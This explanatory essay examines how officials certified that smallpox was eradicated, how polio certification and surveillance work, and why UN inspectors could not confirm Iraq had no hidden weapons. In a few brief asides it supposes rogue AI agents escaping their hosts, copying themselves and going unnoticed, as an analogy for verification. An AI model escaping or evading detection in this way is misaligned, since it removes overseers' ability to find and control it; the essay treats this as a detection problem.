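The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, who developed a rash in the Somali town of Merca on 26 October 1977. The WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980. *Smallpox and its Eradication*, by Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, is the official history of the period in between. Frank Fenner chaired the commission that concluded smallpox was gone, and D. A. Henderson had run the WHO's smallpox unit, so they were describing their own work, though they are frank about some of its mistakes.

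### Why smallpox could be ruled out

Almost everyone who caught smallpox developed a visible rash. Infections without symptoms were rare and did not lead to further cases, the virus did not lie dormant in people, and no animal carried it. The virus could therefore survive only through an unbroken chain of visibly ill people. Laboratories could also confirm suspected cases. Doctors sometimes confused smallpox with chickenpox, but the smallpox virus grows on the membrane of a chick embryo and the chickenpox virus does not.

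Few diseases meet all these conditions. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history, the Rockefeller Foundation's health commission chose yellow fever for worldwide eradication in 1915. That goal became unworkable in the mid-1930s, when researchers realised that animals carried the virus.

One case of smallpox typically led to the next within two or three weeks, so a two-year chain of infection would have needed at least 35 successive cases. If officials had only a 10% chance of noticing each case, they would have missed all 35 about 2.5% of the time. In practice a chain would have needed hundreds of cases, because some branches would have died out. But this calculation assumes that every case had some chance of being noticed, which might not be true where health workers could not go.

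### Two years without a case

In 1962 the WHO's director-general suggested that a country could consider smallpox eradicated after three years without a case, counted from the end of a satisfactory vaccination programme. He probably took the three years from the rules for malaria. In 1967 a WHO scientific group changed the requirement to at least two years since the last known case, in a country whose health workers were actively looking for cases. Fenner and his co-authors call the two years arbitrary and say the group adopted the figure without much discussion.

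Most of the evidence for the two-year requirement came after it was set. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped. The longest gap was about a third of the required 104 weeks. By 1971 an expert committee could report that countries with reasonably good surveillance found any remaining pockets of infection within a year. The WHO's smallpox staff later thought that one year would be enough after an intensive campaign, but they kept the two-year requirement to be safe.

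There is fairly little of this evidence, and it covers only outbreaks that somebody eventually found. It also applies only to smallpox. Polio, which mostly spreads without symptoms, has a three-year waiting period. A waiting period for rogue AI would need its own evidence on how long agents can go unnoticed.

More time could make up for weaker surveillance. The last case in western Africa was in Nigeria in May 1970, and two years later most of the special searches had stopped. A commission that visited in 1976 found thin records for the years since 1972. But local health services in the region had noticed outbreaks of other rare diseases, such as Lassa fever, within six months, and national services within a year. Six years without smallpox was therefore much longer than it should have taken to notice an outbreak.

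### Who decided

The WHO began certification before the last case, starting with South America in 1973. The commission there did its job badly. Its chairman was Brazil's secretary of public health, because the Brazilian government had insisted on him. The members examined the records superficially, then recommended that the whole continent continue routine vaccination.

The WHO changed its approach for Indonesia the following year. It asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members of the commission, because those countries would be most at risk if smallpox was still there. One member had heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other believed that smallpox was almost certainly spreading in the slums of Jakarta. WHO staff welcomed their doubts, because other countries would be more likely to trust a finding that had persuaded sceptics. From then on, officials of the country under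 inspection rarely sat on its commission. Each commission had to conclude either that it was satisfied or that it would be once the country took certain further steps.

In October 1977, two weeks before Maalin fell ill, the WHO brought 17 experts to Geneva to advise on certifying the rest of the world. The resulting scheme set the evidence required for each country according to the risk there.

| Countries | Evidence required | Examples |
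|---|---|---|
| Smallpox was endemic (continuously present) in 1967 or later | Detailed report and a visit by an international commission | India, Somalia |
| Not endemic in 1967, but close to infected areas or poorly monitored | Visit by selected experts | China, Thailand |
| Detailed information was missing | Detailed report | Saudi Arabia, Madagascar |
| All others | Signed statement that there had been no case for at least two years | Iceland |

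Seventy-nine countries needed more than a signed statement. International commissions certified 63 of them, and experts assessed the remaining 16 by other means. Another 121 countries and territories sent statements.

Early in 1978 most of the Geneva experts became members of a Global Commission, which would make the final decision. The WHO wanted outsiders to decide because its own staff had a stake in the programme's success. But some members were insiders, including Henderson and Abdullahi Deria, who had directed Somalia's campaign.

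### How the commissions checked

A commission usually had three or four weeks, so it could examine only a tiny share of a country's people. Its main task was to judge whether the country's own searches would have found a case if there had been one. Members first read the government's report, which described the last outbreaks, the reporting system and every search since. They then split up, alone or in pairs, and chose for themselves which villages and clinics to visit, concentrating on areas with the poorest records or the highest risk. Altogether, 76 experts from 48 countries served on these commissions.

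Official reports alone were not enough. In 1971, neither the Indian government nor the WHO knew about serious outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal until an American epidemiologist noticed smallpox patients in a television news film. Countries therefore had to search for cases, and the WHO wanted proof that they had searched properly.

In the last countries to have smallpox, including India, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Somalia, thousands of workers went from house to house several times, taking three to four weeks for each search. Separate teams then revisited some of the same places at random and asked people whether anyone had come and whether they knew about the reward for reporting a case. The authorities raised the reward from time to time, so the teams could tell from the amount people named how recently they had heard about it. In Somalia, between 68% and 81% of those interviewed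 in each round of checks knew about the reward, including among nomads.

The idea of rewarding people for reporting cases came from Indonesia, where local officials had hidden cases because they feared punishment. Some Indian health officers also hid cases, but a reward gave their junior staff a reason to bypass them and report cases. In 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case anywhere in the world. Reports arrived even from France and the United States, but all were false alarms, and nobody collected the reward.

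Survey teams looked for evidence of past smallpox by examining children up to the age of 15 for facial scars. The severe form of the disease, variola major, left lasting scars on about 70% of survivors in Asia. The teams asked when any scarred child had been ill, which villagers usually remembered, and the youngest scarred child showed roughly when smallpox had last been in the area. The surveys also tested the teams, because a team that found no scarred children in a place where smallpox had once been common had probably not looked carefully. Surveys in 39 African and Asian countries found no child whose illness was more recent than the last reported case.

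This method did not work for variola minor, the milder form of smallpox and the last to survive in Africa. A follow-up in Somalia found that only 7% of patients had five or more facial scars a year later. Health workers there looked for chickenpox instead. If they were finding most cases of chickenpox, they would presumably have found smallpox as well. They sent samples from these patients to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow, in case a doctor had mistaken smallpox for chickenpox.

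In 1974 India added a rumour register, which listed every suspected case of smallpox and later every case of fever with a rash. A qualified person investigated each entry. The laboratories tested 288 specimens from around the world in 1974, 4,650 in 1978 and 4,280 in 1979. They found no smallpox virus in any specimen after October 1977.

### The Horn of Africa

Ethiopia and Somalia were the last two countries with endemic smallpox, and they were at war with each other during part of the search for remaining cases. *The Completion of Global Certification*, another chapter of the history, describes the searches there and in neighbouring Kenya and Djibouti.

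| Country | Searches | Specimens tested, 1978–79 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 20,322 of 20,828 farmers' associations visited in six months | 2,210 |
| Somalia | Nine national searches, with 31,199 cases of fever and rash investigated | 2,720 |
| Kenya | About 440,000 people contacted in four northern districts, some more than once | 1,599 |
| Djibouti | Two national searches | 142 |

All 6,671 specimens were negative. The weak point was the Ogaden, a desert in Ethiopia. The Somali army overran it in July 1977, while smallpox was still spreading in southern Somalia, and Ethiopian searchers had to leave. Guerrillas had already kidnapped a WHO epidemiologist, who turned up a week later in northern Somalia, and gunmen had held one of the programme's helicopter pilots for ransom.

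The WHO then organised searches from the Somali side. It hired local people who had worked for the Ethiopian programme and stayed behind. In November 1977 the guerrillas allowed a WHO epidemiologist, Mohamed El Naggar, to enter. His 20 searchers covered 33,000 houses, and independent checks found that they had reached 94.6% of the houses they were supposed to visit.

Four of the 151 specimens from the Ogaden contained a few poxvirus particles. Two of them contained vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine, because workers had lifted the scabs with needles already used for vaccination. An epidemiologist investigated the third case and ruled out smallpox. Nobody could re-examine the fourth patient, whose specimen dated from July 1977, but eight months of searching in the same district found no smallpox.

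In October 1979, four commissions with 20 members in total visited the four countries and then met in Nairobi. On 26 October, exactly two years after Maalin's rash appeared, they certified that smallpox was gone from the Horn of Africa.

### China

China was a harder case because the WHO had almost no information about it. The People's Republic joined only in 1972, and its officials thought a brief statement that smallpox had ended around 1960 was enough. WHO staff asked travellers to look for scarred faces and received about 15 reports, all of adults. In 1975 Nepal's smallpox programme examined 2,350 Tibetan refugees and found 43 with scars, none younger than 14.

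In 1978 China refused a visit by the Commission, and the WHO spent a year on informal diplomacy. In July 1979 Fenner and a colleague visited Beijing, Shanghai and Yunnan, the province with the last known endemic cases. They felt confident that the country's reporting system would have detected any outbreak after 1960. A survey in Yunnan had found nobody under 20 with smallpox scars. In August the WHO asked the Global Commission's members whether to certify China at once. Eight said yes, five wanted to discuss it and six did not reply.

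The Commission met in Geneva from 6 to 9 December 1979. After hearing from two Chinese experts and considering a further report on Tibet, it certified China, along with Cambodia. It concluded that smallpox had been eradicated throughout the world and that there was no evidence it would return as an endemic disease. In May 1980 the delegates of all 155 member states accepted both conclusions.

But the Chinese evidence had left out outbreaks in northern China between 1962 and 1965, with 318 reported cases. The WHO learned of them years later. They came from variolation, an old practice of deliberately infecting people with smallpox virus to make them immune. Local practitioners had stored the virus in sealed jars with honey and kept it active by inoculating their own children each year. When vaccine ran short, they inoculated other people's children too. Zhao Kai, who had investigated these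 outbreaks, was one of the three scientists who prepared China's report for the WHO.

The finding was still correct, because 14 years had passed since the last of these cases, but the omission shows the limits of the method. Fenner was right that Chinese officials would notice such outbreaks, but that did not mean they would tell the WHO. The scar surveys covered Yunnan and Tibet, not the northern areas where the outbreaks happened.

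### The virus in freezers

The WHO defined eradication as the end of the illness, not the destruction of the virus. Inspectors could check whether people were still catching smallpox from one another, but could not search every laboratory freezer. The WHO asked all countries which laboratories held the virus and identified at least 76. By July 1978, 62 of them had destroyed their stocks or handed them over.

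The following month Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox. She died in September, the last person known to have died of the disease. The virus came from the university's virology laboratory, which was experimenting with it. The laboratory's head, Henry Bedson, had served on the commissions that certified Afghanistan and Pakistan in 1976. The Global Commission treated the outbreak like an imported case, so the two-year wait did not restart. This was consistent with the definition, which already excluded contained importations, but it meant that someone could die of smallpox without changing the finding that the disease was gone.

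Two official stocks of smallpox virus remain, in the United States and Russia, and governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy them. The list of laboratories holding the virus was incomplete. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of the virus that seemed to date from the 1950s, and government scientists grew live virus from two.

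The WHO kept a reserve of vaccine in case smallpox was not gone or the virus escaped again. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, also part of the history, the reserve was enough for some 300 million people at the end of 1985. The WHO's advisers decided a few months later that it was no longer necessary. By then no country was routinely vaccinating the public.

Nobody has found a naturally spread case since Maalin's, almost 49 years ago. This is stronger evidence than anything the Commission had in 1979. Most people alive today have never had the vaccine, so any chain of infection the searchers missed would have spread far more easily than before, and nearly every patient would have had a rash.

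## Why does polio take longer to certify?

The WHO could rule out smallpox by looking for rashes, but most people who catch polio show no sign of it. Wild type 1, the strain that still circulates, paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects. The others can still pass the virus on, mainly through their faeces. Epidemiologists call continued spread without detected cases "silent circulation".

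If each polio infection has an independent 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, a chain of 200 infections has a 37% chance of causing none, and it takes about 600 infections to bring that chance down to 5%. A chain of 35 polio infections has an 84% chance of causing no paralysis, so even perfect reporting of paralysis would usually miss it, whereas 35 successive smallpox cases could hardly have gone unnoticed. A rogue agent that did nothing its host's owner could notice would be hard to detect for the same reason.

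### Three years without the virus

In 1988 the WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio, which then caused about 350,000 cases a year. The resulting campaign, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, set a longer wait than the two years used for smallpox. Certification could begin once at least three years had passed since anyone last found wild virus, provided that surveillance was good enough to have found it (Kew, Cochi and colleagues, 2014, *Possible Eradication of Wild Poliovirus Type 3*).

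The Americas were the first region to be certified polio-free, in 1994, after three years without a case. According to *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, the decision relied on a statistical analysis of the region's surveillance records, with a theoretical model as further support. Eichner and Dietz published such a model in 1996, for a population in which most infections cause no symptoms. They calculated that the probability that the virus was still spreading fell to 5% about three years after the last case of paralysis.

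Their model assumed that health workers would report every case of paralysis. Later researchers changed the assumptions and got different waiting periods. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* contrasts general models, which could require three years or more without a case, with models of northern Nigeria, which required only one. Events in Nigeria soon showed that one year was too short.

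### Would anyone have noticed?

Three years without a detection mean little if nobody was looking for the virus, so the certifying bodies also check each country's surveillance. Most of this surveillance depends on doctors reporting children under 15 who develop sudden limp paralysis, whatever the cause. Health workers then send stool samples from these children to a laboratory.

| Measure | Target |
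|---|---|
| Reported paralysis not caused by polio | At least 1 case a year per 100,000 children under 15, or 2 in countries where polio is endemic |
| Paralysed children with adequate stool samples | At least 80% |
| Sewage samples containing any enterovirus, the family that includes polio | At least 50% |

The first target counts paralyzed children who do not have polio. Other illnesses cause the same kind of paralysis at a fairly steady rate, so a district that reports none has probably stopped looking. Smallpox workers in Somalia used chickenpox in the same way. Adequate stool sampling means two samples, taken more than 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, that reach the laboratory in good condition.

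Sewage testing can detect polio in people without symptoms, because they still shed the virus. But it covers only the people whose waste reaches a sampling site. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification*, the WHO's African Region had 528 sites in 2025, covering an estimated 789 million people, or 56% of its population. Planners aim for about 100,000 people per site, and 528 sites of that size would sample about 53 million people, or less than 4% of the region's population. The 789 million presumably includes everyone in the districts or provinces that have a site.

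### Who certifies

Polio certification has three levels. Each country's national committee reports to one of six regional commissions, which reviews the evidence for its region. The Global Commission reviews the regional reports and certifies to the WHO's Director-General that transmission has stopped worldwide.

Polio certification mainly separates the people who run the vaccination campaigns from the outside experts who judge the results. The tiers of commissions are less independent of one another. All six members of the Global Commission are the chairs of the regional commissions, and its chair, David Salisbury, also chairs the European one. They know the evidence well, but each of them helps to review a regional finding they have already approved. They also depend on WHO staff to organise their work and on national programmes for the data. The smallpox commissions depended on national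 reports too, but their members then travelled to villages they had chosen to check.

Wild poliovirus has three types, and immunity to one does not protect against the others. The commissions have therefore certified that individual types are gone worldwide and that all wild poliovirus is gone from individual regions.

| Certificate | Last detection | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2, worldwide | 1999, in India | 2015 |
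| Wild type 3, worldwide | 2012, in Nigeria | 2019 |
| Americas | About 1991 | 1994 |
| South-East Asia | 2011 | 2014 |
| Africa | 2016, in Nigeria | 2020 |

The Western Pacific was certified polio-free in 2000 and Europe in 2002. The only region still not certified is the Eastern Mediterranean, which includes Afghanistan and Pakistan.

A regional certificate means that the region's own virus is gone, but virus can still arrive from elsewhere. Kew and colleagues describe outbreaks of imported type 1 in Europe and the Western Pacific in 2010 and 2011. Virus from Pakistan later caused an outbreak in southern Africa. Officials declared it over in 2024, and Africa kept its certificate. In 2025 a sewage test in Germany found wild type 1. These regions have eliminated the virus locally, but it has not been eradicated worldwide, so they have to keep vaccinating and testing.

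### Israel in 2013

The WHO's European Region, which includes Israel, had been certified polio-free for eleven years when laboratories found wild poliovirus type 1 in Israel's sewage in 2013. They kept finding it for months, although no child in the country developed paralysis.

Since 2005 Israel had used only the injected vaccine, which contains killed virus. This protects the vaccinated child, but *The Last Mile in Polio Eradication* explains that only the oral vaccine, which contains live weakened virus, has an established role in producing the gut immunity that blocks transmission. Vaccinated Israeli children could therefore catch the virus and pass it on without becoming ill. High coverage with the injected vaccine had removed paralysis, the symptom that most surveillance relies on. If Israel had counted only the years since its last case, the count would have kept rising while the virus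 spread. The authorities responded by also giving children the oral vaccine.

### Nigeria in 2016

Nigeria's last known case occurred on 24 July 2014, and the country was declared to have interrupted transmission in September 2015. A modelling study with data up to March 2015 had estimated an 84% chance that the virus was gone. If it was not, the estimated chance of detecting a case by the end of 2015 was more than 99%.

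In July 2016, after 23 months without a detection, poliovirus turned up in four patients with paralysis and four of their healthy contacts in Borno, a state in north-east Nigeria. Its closest known relative was a virus last detected in 2013, and the resemblance was weak. Poliovirus accumulates mutations as it spreads, so this suggested that it had circulated undetected for years and had not arrived from abroad.

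Conflict had made parts of Borno inaccessible, yet Nigeria's surveillance figures looked excellent, with most districts reporting paralysis at ten times the target rate or more. A high rate shows that health workers are finding paralysed children in the places they can reach, but cases can still be missed in a village that nobody can enter.

Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, went back to work out how confident officials should have been. They used the scenario trees that vets developed for cattle diseases. For an infected child to come to light through paralysis, four things have to happen:

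- the infection causes paralysis (0.5%)
- somebody reports it (about 90%, adjusted for each district)
- health workers collect adequate stool samples (the district's own record)
- the laboratory finds the virus (97%)

If 95% of stool samples are adequate, these steps give each infection about a 0.4% chance of detection. A second tree covered sewage sampling, which reached only about 3% of a Nigerian district's population in an average month.

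The design prevalence was one infection per 100,000 children in at least one of the country's 774 districts. Between 2014 and 2016, the whole system had only a 5–9% chance of detecting that much infection in a given month, so evidence of freedom built up slowly. Under the formula for the probability of freedom, starting at 50% and with a 7% chance of detection each month, 23 months without a finding raise the probability to about 84%. The full model, which also allowed for reintroduction from abroad, gave 85%, with an uncertainty interval of 77% to 90%. For the period from 2016 to Africa's certification in August 2020, it gave 98%.

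Both results are consistent with what happened, as Nightingale and colleagues say, but two episodes are a weak test. An estimate of 85% would have been consistent with either outcome in 2016. The result also depends on the design prevalence. At one infection per 10,000 children, the model would have shown high confidence by mid-2015, while the virus was still spreading. The researchers took that mismatch as support for their stricter choice, but a commission judging Afghanistan or Pakistan would have to choose a prevalence without knowing whether the virus was still spreading.

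The model may also be too optimistic about places like Borno. It treats paralysis reports and sewage tests as independent, but fighting can stop both at once. Nightingale and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two and expected it to lengthen the wait only slightly.

### From a fixed rule to a judgement

In June 2022 the Global Commission decided that three years without detection might no longer be the right test everywhere. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* describes the replacement as a "flexible" approach of judging the usual surveillance figures in light of each area's political and other circumstances.

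The Commission had two main reasons. Sewage testing had spread to many countries and genetic analysis had improved, so it might take less than three years to be confident that the virus was gone. If every recent virus from an area belongs to a known family and the families disappear one by one, that is better evidence than a falling number of cases. Salisbury also argued that countries' circumstances differ too much for one rule, since a single waiting period would apply equally to a country with thorough testing and a country with closed-off districts.

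Nigeria's record is a reason to be careful with the first argument. In mid-2016 its surveillance exceeded the targets nearly everywhere, and a commission free to shorten the wait might well have accepted that as sufficient. The three-year rule, arbitrary or not, prevented that mistake. Better evidence also saved little time there. For the years after 2016, the model by Nightingale and colleagues, even with sewage tests included, reached 95% confidence only about two months earlier than Eichner and Dietz's 2.9 years.

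The flexible approach could also lead a commission to wait longer than three years where health workers can't reach parts of a country, which would have suited Borno. But a fixed number is easier to defend to governments and donors who want a declaration. Under the flexible approach, commissioners have to explain, while the programme is short of money, why a particular area needs longer. A published threshold for the probability of freedom from polio would give them firmer grounds, if they could agree on the prevalence it assumes.

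### The position in 2026

Wild poliovirus type 1 remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In November 2025, the Global Commission called it "highly unlikely" that transmission would stop by the end of 2026, the programme's target. Even if transmission did stop by then, the Commission said, certification could not be complete before 2029. Regions that already have certificates will then have to show again that they have no wild virus and would have detected any.

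The Commission rated surveillance in both countries as high in quality, but it was concerned about a border closure that, since 12 October 2025, had stopped Afghanistan from sending stool and sewage samples to the testing laboratory in Islamabad. A backlog like this can make polio look rarer than it is, because the case count does not rise until the laboratory tests the samples.

Polio has been an international public health emergency since May 2014, and a WHO committee reviews that status every three months. After its meeting on 14 May 2026, the committee recommended keeping the emergency in place, and the Director-General extended the measures from 21 August. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports that Pakistan and Afghanistan had recorded only four cases so far that year, but that 57 sewage samples in Pakistan had contained the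 virus. The committee warned that the fall in cases did not prove the vaccination campaigns were good enough to end transmission.

By the end of October, the fall in cases had reversed in Afghanistan. *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (Memish and Ahmed, 2026) reports 42 cases there for the year so far, twice the total for 2025. Pakistan had seven, compared with 31 in all of 2025.

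Laboratories are a separate concern. In October 2025, 71 facilities in 21 countries still held polioviruses, and only three had full certificates of safe containment. The Commission had no information on the state of containment in the United States, which has 22 of the 71 facilities.

### When the vaccine spreads

The oral polio vaccine has a drawback that smallpox vaccination did not. Children who receive it shed the weakened virus, which can spread to others. The virus soon dies out if most people nearby are immune, but if many are not, it can pass from child to child for long enough to mutate and regain the ability to paralyse. *The final stages of the global eradication of poliomyelitis* (Grassly, 2013) explains that oral vaccination must therefore stop eventually, although it is also the main tool for stopping the wild virus.

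Type 2 was the first type of wild poliovirus to be certified as eradicated, in 2015. The certificate was a precondition for removing the type 2 component from the live oral vaccine. *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* reports that more than 150 countries switched to a vaccine without it in April and May 2016. Wild type 2 has not returned, so the certificate was correct, but outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 became widespread after the withdrawal. In 2024 they caused 448 cases of paralysis, compared with 99 from wild virus. Health workers fight these outbreaks with a newer type 2 vaccine, which is also live and oral.

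The programme added eliminating vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus to its goals in 2022. The Commission concluded in 2025 that vaccine-derived viruses had in effect replaced wild ones in Africa and that stopping them was just as urgent.

These outbreaks test surveillance in a way that its targets cannot. African laboratories keep finding vaccine-derived virus, which the Commission takes as confirmation that they would find wild virus too. This argument holds only where the laboratories find the vaccine-derived virus early. Between 2022 and late 2025 they detected 204 "orphan" viruses, which differ so much from any known relative that they must have spread unseen for some time. Most came from Nigeria and Chad, and the Commission is concerned about gaps in surveillance around Lake Chad, the area that includes Borno.

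Declaring an outbreak over poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *World Polio Day* (Ake, 2026) reports that independent assessors confirmed the end of type 2 outbreaks in five African countries in 2026. In Madagascar, however, health workers detected type 1 again after officials declared an earlier outbreak over in 2025.

Patients with certain immune disorders can also shed vaccine-derived virus long after vaccination, so ending wild transmission would not remove this source of virus. In 2025, Algeria reported the first documented outbreak that appears to have started from such a patient.

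Current plans would end use of the remaining oral vaccine in 2031, if the Commission has first certified the end of wild type 1 and of vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks. Countries would then rely on the injected vaccine, which allowed the virus to spread unnoticed in Israel, and sewage tests would be the main way to find the virus. In the WHO's European Region, 43 countries already use only the injected vaccine, but just 27 test their sewage for polio.

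## Why could inspectors not show that Iraq had no hidden weapons?

Poliovirus can spread unnoticed, but a government that hides weapons can also learn what inspectors look for and plan around it. Inspectors in Iraq faced such a government for most of the 1990s. By March 2003 they still could not say that Iraq's banned weapons were gone. The United States and its allies invaded that month, partly on the claim that Iraq had kept some, but found no stockpile.

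### The bargain of 1991

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. By the Gulf War of January 1991 it also had biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up all of these, along with missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometres. Iraq had to declare what it had, and inspectors would check the declaration and supervise the destruction. The new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered the nuclear programme. Once nothing remained, the Council could lift the economic sanctions on Iraq.

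Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the later inspections, reported that the inspectors had eliminated more banned weapons than the war had. But Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council that "declare and verify" too often turned into "hide and seek". The job, which the Council had expected to be short, was unfinished when the inspectors left in December 1998.

### Subtracting what is gone

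To work out what might be left, the inspectors used material balance accounting:

remaining = made + imported − used − destroyed

The method is simple, but it needs records for every term. If a country makes 10,000 litres of a substance and destroys all of it, but can document the destruction of only 9,000 litres, the balance shows 1,000 litres missing. The balance would be the same if the country had hidden 1,000 litres.

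One such gap was in Iraq's account of its chemical bombs. Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 of them between 1983 and 1988, but in 1998 an inspector found a document in an air force safe that gave the number dropped as 13,000. Iraqi officials took the document from her, and Iraq handed it over only years later. The difference was 6,500 bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

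The suspicion that Iraq had a stockpile of anthrax, a bacterium that can kill people who inhale its spores, rested on a longer chain of reasoning. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) sets out that reasoning. It is a working document by the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which replaced UNSCOM and was headed by Blix.

| Basis | Litres of anthrax produced |
|---|---|
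| Iraq's declaration | 8,445 |
| UNSCOM, from missing growth media (the nutrients that bacteria grow in) | 15,000–25,000 |
| UNSCOM, from the capacity of Iraq's fermenters | 22,000–39,000 |
| UNMOVIC, from information about stocks in 1991 | about 15,400 |

UNSCOM's two estimates are of how much Iraq could have made, not how much it actually made. UNMOVIC based its estimate on information it considered credible, which indicated that Iraq had 7,000 litres more biological agent at the time of the war than it declared. The extra agent was most likely all anthrax.

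Other evidence was consistent with this figure. Inspectors had found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any. That plant and Al Hakam, the main production site, could together have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January 1991. This would have taken about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen.

UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had stored about 10,000 litres of anthrax in bulk away from Al Hakam. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its bulk stocks at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC thought this improbable, because Iraq was busy cleaning the site at the time and expected inspectors any day. It therefore reached a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed the 10,000 litres and that they might still exist.

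The evidence suggested that Iraq had not destroyed the anthrax where and when it claimed, but Iraq may have destroyed it somewhere else. Inspectors had detected live anthrax at the declared disposal site, but they could not tell how much Iraq had poured out there.

Material balance would be even less useful for counting copies of an AI model. It works for things made from other materials, such as bombs or computer chips. Copying a file uses up no materials, so investigators could not work out the maximum number of copies from what was used to make them.

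### How Iraq lost the inspectors' trust

Early in the inspections, in June 1991, Iraq blocked inspectors at two sites and removed banned equipment. It later admitted that it had kept some weapons for about two months after Resolution 687 because it thought its existence was under threat.

According to Iraq, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamal, the president's son-in-law and head of military industry, ordered the destruction of the remaining weapons in July 1991. Iraqi staff carried it out without inspectors present, although Resolution 687 required international supervision. Iraq said it had wanted to remove items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process", and that it had also destroyed most of the records. This instead made the process longer and more complicated, because inspectors had to reconstruct quantities from fragments, soil samples and memories. A company that found escaped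 AI agents and quietly deleted them, along with the logs, would leave later investigators with a similar problem.

Iraq also decided to hide its biological programme, and converted Al Hakam into a civilian plant as a disguise. UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of the programme by early 1995, and on 1 July Iraq admitted to producing biological agents on a large scale, but not to putting them in weapons.

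Hussein Kamal defected to Jordan in early August. Iraq blamed him for the cover-up and handed over boxes of documents from his chicken farm. In new declarations, it then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It declared five anthrax warheads, but UNSCOM's analysis of the warhead remains suggested at least seven.

Iraq had made false declarations for four years and corrected them only when it had little choice, so inspectors had good reason to assume that missing documents were hidden. No UN weapons inspectors were in the country from the end of 1998 to November 2002.

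### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

Iraq let inspectors return under the threat of war, and they started work on 27 November 2002. By the end of February, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, according to Scoop's summary of UNMOVIC's quarterly report. Iraq generally gave prompt access.

The inspectors found several violations but no stockpile. They found some empty 122 mm rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, which Iraq said it had overlooked since 1991. They also found a laboratory quantity of a chemical used to make mustard gas and, in a scientist's home, about 3,000 pages of documents, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. A new missile, the Al Samoud 2, was found to have flown 183 kilometres in a test. Iraq agreed to destroy these missiles and had destroyed 34 by 7 March.

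On that day, Blix (2003) reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* on claims that intelligence agencies had made. Inspectors had looked for mobile laboratories making biological weapons and found mobile food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment. They had used ground-penetrating radar to look for underground factories and found none.

UNMOVIC still had about 100 unresolved issues, which it had grouped into 29 clusters with suggestions for how Iraq could settle each one. Some were probably impossible to settle. Iraq offered to measure the anthrax it had dumped in 1991, but Blix pointed out that even an accurate measurement would not show how much Iraq had produced. Without that number, inspectors could not calculate how much might be left. He thought the most important tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

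The IAEA was more definite about nuclear weapons. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, its experts had checked the main allegations one by one:

- Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, allegedly for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Design documents, purchase records and interviews all pointed to ordinary rockets.
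- Iraq had bought strong magnets. None of those it declared could be used directly in a centrifuge.
- Documents described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The IAEA compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded that they were not authentic.

ElBaradei could say more than Blix partly because a nuclear programme is harder to hide. Making material for a bomb normally takes a large industrial plant and leaves radioactive traces, and the IAEA had already removed Iraq's weapons-usable material and destroyed the plants. UN News reported in *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* that ElBaradei told the Council in February that inspectors could assess whether a state had a nuclear weapons programme even without its full cooperation. Blix could not make that claim about a few thousand litres of liquid anthrax. Anthrax grows in the same fermenters that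 companies use for vaccines, and UNMOVIC saw nothing to stop Iraq from resuming production on its earlier scale.

### Two readings of the same record

The American government treated the gaps in Iraq's accounting as proof that it still had weapons. Fox News (2015) quotes the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, on the missing anthrax: "This is evidence, not conjecture. This is true." By this reasoning, a country that had lied for years and could not account for its weapons must still have them, and searches found nothing only because it had hidden them well.

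Iraqi officials argued that, without evidence of banned weapons, they deserved the benefit of the doubt. Some Security Council members did not go that far, but thought the inspections were working and wanted to give them more time. Others insisted that Iraq had made no strategic decision to comply, according to a United Nations press release (2003).

Blix said that UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. This was accurate, but it gave the Council little help with a decision it had to make within weeks. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the war began the next day. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) recalled that he presented his plan for the remaining work on 19 March and that the Council "naturally" took no decision on it.

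### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than 1,200 people, could search anywhere and question Iraqi officials in custody. Charles Duelfer, who directed its final report, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

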